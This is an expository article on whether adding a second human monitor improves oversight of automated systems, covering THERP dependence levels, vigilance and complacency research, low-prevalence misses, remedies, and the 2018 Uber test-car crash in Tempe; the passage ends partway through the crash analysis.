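# One overseer or several: redundancy in the human monitoring of automated systems

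## What a second monitor is supposed to add

In supervisory control, a machine carries out a task while a person monitors it. For example, an autopilot holds an aircraft's course while a pilot follows the instruments, or a control system regulates the pressure in a chemical plant while an operator watches the displays. The person has to notice when the machine fails, work out what has happened and intervene in time.

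In 1983, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with this division of labour in a paper called "The ironies of automation". According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), her first irony was that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution becomes. The automation handles the ordinary cases and leaves the operator with the ones its designers did not foresee.

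A *monitor* is a person or system that watches an automated system and can raise an alarm or intervene. A human monitor is also called an *overseer*. In a *single-monitor design*, one person is the only check on the machine's failures, so any lapse by that person directly affects the outcome. The obvious remedy is a second check. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports that more than one person typically monitors the system in safety-critical, highly automated workplaces.

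A second monitor can be a person or an automated system. *Human redundancy* means giving the same monitoring task to more than one person, so that one can catch what another misses. In *parallel redundancy* two people watch at the same time; in *sequential redundancy* one checks after the other, as an inspector goes over a technician's work. An *automated cross-check* keeps a single overseer and adds a second system that tests the behaviour of the first system, or of the overseer, and warns or acts by itself. For example, a separate sensor can check the machine and trip a pump when the pressure passes a limit, or a camera can check the overseer and sound a buzzer when a driver looks away from the road. Including the lone overseer as the baseline, there are four arrangements to compare.

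Timing matters a good deal in the choice between parallel and sequential checks. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives the example of a technician who tests a backup diesel generator every Monday and forgets, one time in a hundred, to put it back in service. An inspector checks straight afterwards and overlooks the slip one time in ten, so one test in a thousand leaves the plant without its backup for a week. If a further check after 96 hours overlooks the fault one time in twenty, the generator stays out of service for about 100 hours on average after a slip the inspector missed, instead of 168. The late check is useful for a backup generator because it shortens the time without one, but it would not help with a machine that can do its damage in two seconds.

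### How a monitor fails

A monitor can fail to report a real fault in the machine's behaviour (a *miss*) or report a fault that does not exist (a *false alarm*). Most of the research concerns misses, and researchers have separate names for several of their causes.

The *vigilance decrement* is the tendency for people to detect fewer signals, or detect them more slowly, as a watch goes on. *Automation complacency* is checking an automated system too little, typically because it has seldom failed. *Automation bias* is trusting the system's output, or its lack of an alert, over other available evidence. A complacent operator does not check the second gauge, whereas a biased one may check it and still believe the system.

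*Situation awareness* is the overseer's grasp of what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. An operator might not see that a tank is emptying (a failure at the first level), or see it without connecting it to an open valve (the second), or make the connection but not realise that the tank will be dry in ten minutes (the third).

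One more cause appears only when there is company. *Social loafing* is the reduction in individual effort when people share a task with others.

Some of these causes are likely to affect both monitors at once, so it matters which one is at work. Complacency grows out of the machine's good record, which both monitors know, and automation bias starts from the machine's output, which both monitors see. The degree to which one monitor's miss makes the other's more likely is their *dependence*, and it largely determines the value of a second monitor.

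### Two monitors, one formula

Suppose that two monitors each miss a share p of the machine's failures, and that an alarm from either is enough. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same failure in a share p² of cases. Two people who each overlook one failure in ten would together overlook one in a hundred. People who ask for a second monitor usually have this calculation in mind.

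Let r be the correlation between the two monitors' misses: 0 if they are unrelated, 1 if both people miss exactly the same failures. For two yes-or-no events of equal probability p, the covariance is the probability that both happen minus p², and the variance of each is p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives r. Rearranging,

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

Dividing this by p gives p + r(1 − p), the second monitor's miss rate on the failures the first has missed, which are the ones the second is there to catch. For positive r, this rate never drops below r, however small p becomes, so adding a second monitor reduces the overall miss rate by at most a factor of 1/r. With a correlation of 1/20, even two excellent monitors together miss at least a twentieth of what one of them would miss alone.

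The correlation can be well above zero even if neither person influences the other, because the same failures can be hard for both to detect. R. G. Easterling, in an appendix to Swain and Guttmann's handbook, models this kind of dependence by averaging over the conditions that two tasks share. In an invented example, 90 percent of machine failures are plain and 10 percent are obscure. Each of two people misses 5 percent of the plain failures and 55 percent of the obscure ones, for an overall miss rate of 10 percent. The two never speak, and on any given failure their misses are independent. Yet both miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 0.0325 of all failures, which is more than three times p², and r is 0.25.

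In an *independent check*, the monitor must neither see the other monitor's verdict nor share the other's source of error. Putting the two people in separate rooms keeps them from seeing each other's verdicts, but they may still share a source of error.

### Five levels of dependence

Engineers who estimate the risk of nuclear accidents have had to quantify this dependence for decades. Swain and Guttmann's handbook describes the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which divides dependence into five levels. The analyst starts with N, the chance that a person fails at a task alone, and raises it according to how closely the task depends on an earlier one that has failed. The table applies the equations, which the final 1983 edition retains, to two checkers who each miss one failure in ten.

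| Level of dependence | Second checker's miss rate after a first miss | r | That rate at N = 0.1 | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 1/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 1/7 | 0.229 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

These five equations are one formula, p + r(1 − p), with five values of r. For example, (1 + 19N)/20 equals N + (1 − N)/20, so p = N and r = 1/20, and the other rows work the same way. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) combines the five equations into a single weighted average of N and 1, where r is the weight on 1. When both checkers have the same miss rate, r equals the correlation. THERP has matching equations for when the first person succeeds, which lower the second person's miss rate to (1 −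 r)N so that the average over both cases stays at N. If the first checker has a different miss rate, A, the joint miss rate is A × [N + r(1 − N)], and r is still a weight but no longer strictly a correlation.

At zero dependence, then, the second checker cuts misses tenfold; at low dependence, about sevenfold; at high dependence, by less than half. The gap widens as people get better at the job. If each checker misses one failure in a hundred, the second cuts misses a hundredfold at zero dependence but only by half at high dependence.

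Swain and Guttmann consider a person B who checks the work of a person A. They call it "most unusual" for the squared error rate to hold in this case, and they also think complete dependence is unlikely. Under their guidelines, the analyst assumes more dependence when two actions are close together in time and space, when they concern the same part of the plant, and when the people involved are similar in status, training and responsibility. An analyst who is unsure which of two levels fits a pair chooses the higher one.

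Their example is a tax return. If someone adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again from the top, the second check is highly dependent on the first. Adding it from the bottom up makes the dependence low, though not zero, because a badly written 3 may look like an 8 from either direction. If the person waits a day and starts afresh, the arithmetic is practically independent. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the same person will probably misread it the same way the next day, so dependence stays high or complete for that kind of error. An accountant who works from the client's own false but believable list of expenses cannot catch the falsehood at all. The same second check can therefore be independent for one type of error and nearly worthless for another.

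Later work has questioned where dependence comes from. According to Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, most methods in the field inherited from THERP the idea that one error causes the next. He argues that shared conditions produce the dependence, and that the first error need not cause the second. Guidance from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, also models dependence through a change in the context of the later action. Swain and Guttmann had already conceded that almost all dependence in human performance has, in one sense, a common cause. This view seems more useful for pairs of monitors because it directs attention to what they share, such as the display, their training and the time of night.

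Dependence can also be negative. A person who knows that a colleague has just slipped may take extra care, and rivals may compete to find each other's mistakes. In these cases r is below zero, and the chance that both people fail is less than p². Swain and Guttmann left this out, reasoning that such cases are rare in nuclear plants because people there cooperate.

Swain and Guttmann set the five levels by expert judgement, choosing values that gave plausible results, and they called those values interim. An earlier version placed the intermediate levels roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way from N to 1. They dropped it because the first step was too steep. For two tasks with error rates of 1 percent, the chance of failing both rose from 1 in 10,000 at zero dependence to 25 in 10,000 at low dependence. They wrote that much of the handbook rested on their own expertise, and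 added that "we hope that others will verify our speculations". Their chapter also deals mainly with successive tasks by one person, so applying it to two people watching one machine is an extension.

Verification has been slow. Yang and Park, who presented a preliminary attempt to estimate the weights from data in July 2026, report that the equations have been used unmodified for over four decades. In their study, student operators took a simulated nuclear plant through a startup, and the researchers counted how often a student who had failed at one action also failed at a later one. The weight ranged from about 20 to 100 percent across the eight pairs of actions they tabulate, well above THERP's 5 and 14 percent for low and moderate dependence. These figures are weak evidence because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, with one or two in which both actions failed. No first action failed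 more than about five times, so even one double failure would give a weight of about 20 percent or more. The data also come, again, from one person's successive actions rather than from two monitors. The THERP levels are best used to show how much the answer depends on r, and the value of r for any real pair of monitors has to be estimated by observing such pairs.

### When each monitor relaxes

Adding a second monitor may raise each person's miss rate, which has so far stayed fixed at p. People may check less when they know that somebody else is watching, as happened in the experiment reported in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*. If each monitor's miss rate rises from p to q, the pair's miss rate is q² + r·q(1 − q), which should be compared with the p of one person who has nobody to rely on.

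If p is again 0.1 and each monitor relaxes to q = 0.2, a pair with independent misses has a joint miss probability of 0.04. That is four times the 0.01 expected if neither had relaxed, but still clearly better than one attentive person's 0.1. The joint probability rises to 0.048 at low dependence, 0.063 at moderate dependence and 0.12 at high dependence. At high dependence, the plant would do better with one person who knew that nobody else was looking.

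The break-even point is the value of q at which the pair does exactly as well as the lone monitor. Without dependence it is the square root of p, here 0.32, so each person could become three times as careless before the benefit disappeared. The limit falls to 0.27 at moderate dependence and 0.17 at high dependence. Relaxation and dependence can occur separately, but each reduces how much of the other a pair can tolerate before it loses its advantage.

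### Who may raise the alarm

All the calculations above assume that either monitor can raise the alarm. If each monitor gives a false alarm on a share f of the occasions when nothing is wrong, independently of the other, the pair gives one on 2f − f² of them, nearly twice as many. If both must agree before anything happens, false alarms fall to f², but the pair misses a failure whenever either person does, so the miss rate rises to 2p − p². With p = 0.1 that is 0.19, almost double the rate of one person alone.

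Correlation between the monitors' errors reduces both effects. It lowers the false-alarm rate under the either-can-alarm rule by r·f(1 − f), where r is now the correlation between false alarms. It lowers the miss rate under the both-must-agree rule by r·p(1 − p), where r is the correlation between misses. Adding a second monitor who thinks like the first therefore changes little under either rule.

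Because failures are rare, the absolute numbers look more lopsided than the rates. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, 10 of them faulty, and each monitor misses 10 percent of the faulty ones and objects to 1 percent of the sound ones.

| Arrangement | Faults caught, of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9.0 | 100 |
| Either can alarm, r = 0 | 9.9 | 199 |
| Either can alarm, r = 1/2 | 9.45 | 149 |
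| Both must agree, r = 0 | 8.1 | 1 |
| Both must agree, r = 1/2 | 8.55 | 50 |

Under the first rule, an independent second monitor catches 0.9 more faults on average but raises 99 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the consequences of a missed fault and a false alarm are. A false alarm matters little if it only makes someone check a gauge, but much more if it triggers an emergency stop on a motorway.

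Sequential checking can follow either rule, depending on which cases the second checker sees. If the second checker reviews everything the first one passed, the second can add alarms, so the either-can-alarm calculations apply. If the second checker sees only the cases the first one flagged and decides whether to confirm them, an alarm requires both to agree. A reviewer in that position can cancel false alarms, but even an excellent one cannot catch what the first checker missed, because the reviewer never sees those cases.

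A single monitor can also miss fewer faults, but raise more false alarms, by speaking up at a lower level of suspicion. Instructing one person to do this might therefore achieve some of what a second monitor adds when either can raise the alarm. To show that the second person adds something more, researchers have to find fewer misses at the same rate of false alarms, or weigh the extra alarms against the faults caught.

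## How well one person watches a reliable machine

How much a second monitor can add depends on p, the share of failures that one person working alone misses. Bainbridge (1983) gives several reasons to expect p to be high.

Automation tends to leave people with two jobs they do badly, watching for long periods when little happens and intervening suddenly. Designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, and then they ask a person to check the machine. If the machine works faster than the person can think, or uses more variables than the person can consider, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Someone who has watched a plant run itself for a year has also lost skill through lack of practice, although the unforeseen cases left to people call for more skill than usual. Bainbridge cited the psychologist Norman Mackworth's research,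 which suggested that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm could do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks.

People can fail at these jobs in at least three ways: they may not look at the instrument that shows the fault, they may look at it but not notice the fault, or they may notice the fault but not work out what it means in time to act. Eye tracking can show that someone never looked at the instrument, but not whether someone who looked noticed the fault. A louder alarm draws people's attention but doesn't help them work out what the fault means.

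### Half an hour at the clock

The evidence on long watches goes back to the Second World War. According to the National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, British aircrew hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more radar blips as a flight went on, although they had extensive training and good reason to try. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem, and he built a laboratory version of the task, the clock test, which he published in 1948.

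Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved round a blank white face, one step a second. The participant had to report when it occasionally skipped a step. Shalev gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, so only one movement in every 100 to 150 was a skip.

Over a two-hour watch, detection fell by about 10 percent in the first half-hour and more gradually after that. Later experiments with many other tasks have repeated the result, with much of the decline coming early. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites a 1974 review in which the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

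In Mackworth's other conditions, participants who rested for 30 minutes after their first half-hour recovered fully. Those who watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message did worse overall, but their detection rose sharply after an hour, when they received the message, an appeal to try harder. Telling participants to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone made no difference.

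People may detect fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or because they now want more evidence before they report one. Signal detection theory separates the two by using false alarms as well as hits. It measures sensitivity as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. If a person only becomes more reluctant to report, hits and false alarms both fall and d′ stays the same. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that false alarms also decline over a watch, and that in a substantial number of studies the decline in detections is a shift towards caution. Sensitivity itself seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks, with faint signals, rapid events or a load on memory. Some apparent fading of attention may therefore be a change in the observer's estimate of how often signals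 occur.

### Rare targets

A skip on Mackworth's clock lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that airport screeners and radiologists, by contrast, work with images that stay in front of them until they move on. In principle they can look for as long as they need, but people still miss rare targets under these conditions. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to find a tool in displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only one display in a hundred did. They were also much quicker to call a display empty when tools were rare.

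An ideal observer would show some of this increase too. To minimise the total cost of errors, an observer should report a target only when the evidence is at least β times as likely with a target present as with none, where

β = (1 − π)/π × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

and π is the prevalence, the share of displays with a target. If both errors cost the same, β is 1 at a prevalence of 50 percent and 99 at 1 percent. Take an invented observer with a d′ of 3. At 50 percent prevalence the best policy misses 6.7 percent of targets. At 1 percent, the policy with the fewest errors misses 51 percent. Over 10,000 displays it produces about 51 misses and 12 false alarms, whereas the old policy would produce 7 misses and 661 false alarms. Keeping the miss rate at 7 percent makes sense only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. In safety work it may well be that bad, but an observer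 who sees no feedback from misses has little to remind them of it.

Caution about reporting is only part of the effect. The usual interpretation, as Cox (2026) describes it in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, is that people demand more evidence and also give up the search sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reviews eye-tracking studies in which searchers often never fixated the rare target and, when they did, were more likely to dismiss it than a common one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that searchers can get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button so quickly that they press it by mistake. Such slips may matter less in a control room, where an operator who notices the mistake a second later can still act.

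Recruiting a second person leaves the faults as rare as before, so both members of a pair start from the raised miss rate.

### A machine with a good record

People in the clock test and the search experiments look for signals unaided, whereas an overseer usually has to catch what a detecting machine misses. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran what they describe as the first experiments to show that this arrangement harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people flew a simple desktop flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions and caught some of them. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes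 for others.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant automation detected its failures much less often than people with the variable automation. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the pattern of reliability made no difference. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on competing work. With two other tasks to do, people seem to have stopped checking the automated one because it appeared not to need checking.

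Many real overseers will encounter at most one serious failure, so a detection rate averaged over dozens of failures may overstate how well they would do. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested participants with an automated system that failed only once in a half-hour session. Fewer participants noticed the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. The design is realistic but needs many participants, because each person provides only one detection or miss.

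An earlier experiment for the American aviation regulator found almost no complacency. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to report any two at the same altitude on the same path. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced such pairs, and the other half worked without it. The aid announced 22 of the 24 pairs that occurred, missing one early in the session and one near the end. The researchers had told the students who used it that it would miss a few pairs and that catching them was an important part of the job.

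| Group (20 people each) | Missed the early conflict | Mean time to detect it | Missed the late conflict | Mean time to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the aid, which failed here | 0 | 28.2 s | 5 | 26.0 s |
| Without the aid | 0 | 14.1 s | 4 | 23.9 s |

Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed, and students without it caught 36 of the same 40. The only significant difference was that the aided group took twice as long to spot the early conflict. That gap then closed, mainly because the unaided group slowed down as it tired. The result is weaker evidence against complacency than the near-tie suggests, because each group had only 20 people. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in late misses runs from 21 percentage points fewer to 31 points more. Thackray and Touchstone also warned against generalising to real systems that fail far more rarely,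 over much longer periods.

The two experiments are reasonably consistent. The radar students had a single screen and no competing job, like the participants in the flight simulation who detected failures efficiently. The students had also heard in advance that the aid would fail.

The radar task also included an easier signal. When an aircraft's altitude reading failed, three Xs replaced the digits. No student missed this signal in two hours, and the time to report it did not increase. Without the aid, students took an average of 19.8 seconds to notice two aircraft at the same altitude in the first hour and 30.4 seconds in the second. They evidently kept scanning the screen but became slower at detecting a fault that they had to work out by comparing numbers on it.

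### Seeing the fault and understanding it too late

An overseer has to detect failures and also take over when they happen. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested what happens when an automated system fails and the person has to decide alone. Participants made navigation decisions for a car with the help of a simulated expert system, a program that gives advice, until the program failed. Before the failure, their control ranged from deciding everything themselves to leaving everything to the program, with three mixed arrangements in between.

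People who had left everything to the program took longer to decide than people who had been working by hand, and dividing the work between person and program reduced the delay. Measurements of situation awareness showed that full automation impaired participants' understanding but not their perception, probably because the program had been putting the facts together for them. Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop* problem, where the loop is the cycle of observing, deciding and acting.

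A miss rate does not reflect this sort of delay. For a fast machine, p should therefore include every failure the person did not resolve in time, even those the person noticed.

### Exhausted, bored or sensible

Researchers disagree about why a lone monitor's attention fades. One camp holds that watching uses up a limited supply of attention. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews defended this view in their 2008 paper "Vigilance requires hard mental work and is stressful". Much of the evidence for this view comes from experiments on pace. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detect fewer signals, and their performance declines more steeply, when the background events they must inspect come faster, even if the proportion of events that are signals stays the same. People also do worse when the events come at irregular intervals, which keep them from taking short rests.

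The other camp blames monotony, arguing that the task demands so little that attention drifts. Mackworth's telephone message favours this explanation, since a few encouraging words could hardly have restored exhausted mental resources. Thackray and Touchstone's students also rated their boredom on a nine-point scale, and it rose from 3.1 to 6.1 over two hours, while they reported no increase in the effort the task took. But they felt more tired as well, and the full recovery after Mackworth's half-hour break fits either explanation. Experiments with harder tasks do not settle the question. In one, the performance of people watching three displays at once declined from the first signal. In others, people watching 6 to 36 sources hardly declined over several hours, though they missed signals throughout.

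The newest evidence for mind-wandering comes from Dewis and colleagues, who analysed 60 people recruited online. Each person searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for 27 of them and in half for the other 33. The program followed a quarter of the displays by asking whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, especially when targets were rare. Statistical models that left out mind-wandering fitted the data far worse than models that left out prevalence. Dewis and colleagues conclude that mind-wandering explains most of the low-prevalence effect.

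This claim is probably too strong. Each participant searched at only one prevalence, and the models included a separate baseline for each participant, which could account for a difference between the two groups and make prevalence look unimportant. The best-fitting model for displays with a target had no link from prevalence to either accuracy or mind-wandering, so it could not explain why one group missed more. The estimates from the fullest model did show a direct effect of prevalence. The experiment also did not manipulate mind-wandering, so the causal claim rests on self-reports. The results show that mind-wandering accompanies many misses, but not how much of the effect of low prevalence it explains.

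In "Attention and complacency" (2000), Moray and Inagaki raised a different objection, that a monitor who misses a failure has not necessarily been complacent. Someone watching several instruments has to divide their time among them, and even the best division leaves each one unwatched some of the time. Complacency means checking too little, so to show it, researchers have to record how often the person looked and compare that with the best rate.

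A small model, not theirs, shows how that rate behaves. Suppose that failures come at random at a low rate λ, each check costs c in time taken from other work, and an undetected failure costs k per minute. If the person checks every T minutes, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average. The cost per minute is c/T + λkT/2, which is lowest at

T = √(2c/(λk)).

If the machine becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. Each failure goes unnoticed for ten times as long, but the total time the machine spends in undetected failure still falls tenfold. If a failure does irreversible damage within a minute, a person who rationally checks every ten minutes will catch nine in ten failures too late.

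The objection is right about what the detection data can prove, but it fits the experiment of Parasuraman and colleagues less neatly. If the variable automation failed about as often overall as the constant automation, failure rates alone would justify checking both equally often, yet detection differed greatly. A defender of the objection could reply that people have more reason to check a machine when they are unsure of its current state. Either way, whether the person was lazy or sensible matters little to someone designing a safety system. If sensible people check a reliable machine too rarely to catch a fast failure, telling them to be more vigilant will probably not help for long.

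### Outside the laboratory

The effect of rarity has better evidence from real work than the other laboratory findings do. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes an experiment in which mammogram readers missed 30 percent of cancers in ordinary clinical practice but 12 percent of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite studies in which professional airport screeners also missed more when targets were rare. People may miss even more when targets are much rarer. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of the items that appeared less than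 0.15 percent of the time.

Raw miss rates from the workplace are harder to interpret, because they reflect both how rare the targets are and everything else that makes a real tumour or a hidden weapon hard to see. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners.

The vigilance decrement was first observed in the field, among the radar crews, and later studied in the laboratory. For complacency and the out-of-the-loop problem, the best controlled evidence still comes from simulations lasting minutes or hours, with students or other volunteers. Professionals have more training and more at stake, which should help them, but they also watch machines that fail perhaps once in several years, a condition no laboratory session reproduces.

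### Remedies for a lone monitor

Rest is the remedy with the oldest supporting evidence. Mackworth's half-hour break restored performance completely, and rotating people between posts applies the same idea without stopping the watch. If half of the decline comes within 15 minutes, however, a change every half-hour comes after most of the decline has happened. Rotation also has the drawback that a newcomer is fresh but knows less about the current state of the machine. Bainbridge noticed that process operators liked to come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

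Planting test failures makes failures less rare for the person watching. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, though false alarms also rose. Becker and colleagues instead scattered the test targets through the session. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, with a real target in 10 percent of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays with planted targets and feedback improved detection of the real ones, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

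Planted targets mainly improved detection of targets that resembled them. In a later experiment, 81 people searched for a T or an O, and one letter made up 80 percent of the planted targets. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. In a separate eye-tracking experiment, people looked first at shapes similar to the targets they had seen most often, which may explain why the benefit was uneven.

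Planted failures are therefore a limited remedy for automation, because designers can plant only the failures they have thought of, and the overseer is there largely to catch the others. Another difficulty is the number of failures to plant. In the first experiment, planted targets raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 percent. For a machine with 10 faults in 10,000 decisions, reaching 25 percent would take about 3,300 planted faults. Planting fewer may still help people stay engaged. Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener straight afterwards. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted it, compared with those that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging.

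Monitoring the observer has worked less well, at least in visual search. Becker and colleagues review experiments in which an eye tracker showed people, as they searched, which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. This did not make them search more thoroughly or reduce the effect of rarity. Filming participants improved their detection overall but did not remove that effect, and neither did forcing people to wait before answering. Cameras that detect drowsiness or a turned head can catch a person who has stopped looking, like the sole operator of the test car in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, who was looking at a phone. They are of little use when a person faces the road but is thinking about something else.

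The remaining approach is to give the person back some of the work. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) returned an automated task to the operator for a while and then automated it again. In one version this happened at a preset time, and in the other it depended on how well the person had been monitoring. Both versions improved detection of later automation failures. The mixed arrangements that Endsley and Kiris tested also shortened the delay after a failure. Shared control can maintain a person's skill and understanding, which rest and test targets do not. But it gives up some of the benefit of automation, and for some machines, such as one that must react within a second, there is no part of the task that a person could usefully take over.

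## A test car with one operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each automated car that Uber tested on public roads. One sat in the driver's seat, watching the road and ready to take over. The other, the event tagger, sat in the passenger seat, followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October of that year, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division developing the cars, gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

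The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber told the investigators that using one operator per car let it run more cars, and that a new tablet on the centre console had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both jobs. Tagging an event while the car was moving took one or two touches of the screen, but the operator had to look away from the road to do it.

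The tagger's job was to record events, not to be ready to brake, and a person typing on a laptop is not watching the road. Uber therefore went from one full-time monitor and one occasional monitor to a single monitor with an extra task.

### The last six seconds

The car was a modified Volvo SUV that drove itself around a mapped loop of 11.2 miles. Its software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted the object's path from its type and earlier positions. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's earlier positions. Herzberg's classification kept changing, so the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

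| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Leaves a curve and enters the straight | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Software reclassifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Software reclassifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
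| 1.2 | Software recognises an emergency and withholds braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Steers left |

Uber called the delay in braking "action suppression". If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 0.71 g, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber wanted to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash when the delay ended, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

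The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 73 feet from the point of impact. Tempe police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g, so full braking at that instant would, on paper, have stopped it in about 68 feet, just short of Herzberg. If the brakes had taken a fifth of a second to respond, the car would have hit her at about 14 mph instead of 39. An operator who had just looked up would have had hardly any time to act.

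An attentive driver would have had longer to start braking, which the NTSB put at 2 to 4 seconds. It estimated 3.5 seconds if the driver had seen Herzberg when the radar detected her, and 1.9 seconds if the driver had been following the curve and had not noticed her until the car reached the straight.

The lower figure is probably an underestimate. The NTSB seems to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time left at constant speed, but a braking car covers only half as much ground in those 2.1 seconds as one at constant speed. Correcting for this adds most of a second. Visibility was also good enough. In a police reconstruction under the same lighting, an officer driving the car saw a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, but was going only 5 mph and presumably expected to see someone.

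### Habit and supervision

The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On the night of the crash, while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. On the first loop, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds.

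The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. The long record of uneventful trips fits that explanation, but the evidence does not show that her checking declined as the trips accumulated. Investigators would have needed recordings of her earlier trips to show that, and they found no sign that Uber had ever reviewed any. A gradual loss of vigilance doesn't explain what happened either, because her account was streaming a television programme from 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. She seems to have decided in advance that the car didn't need her full attention.

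Uber banned phone use and had a camera pointing at the operator, so it could detect violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 operators who had broken the rule. Its policy called for dismissal, but it dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The count covers months with two people in the car and months with one, so it cannot show whether a second person discouraged phone use.

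Supervisors rarely looked at the videos, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber encouraged operators to report their colleagues, but it then took the second person, the colleague most likely to see a violation, out of the car. Because video checks usually depended on such reports, this change made them less likely too. The operator had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

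### The emergency braking that Uber switched off

The car came with Volvo's own collision-avoidance system, City Safety, which could warn the driver and then brake automatically. This automated cross-check did not depend on Uber's software or the operator's attention, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever the car drove itself. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's.

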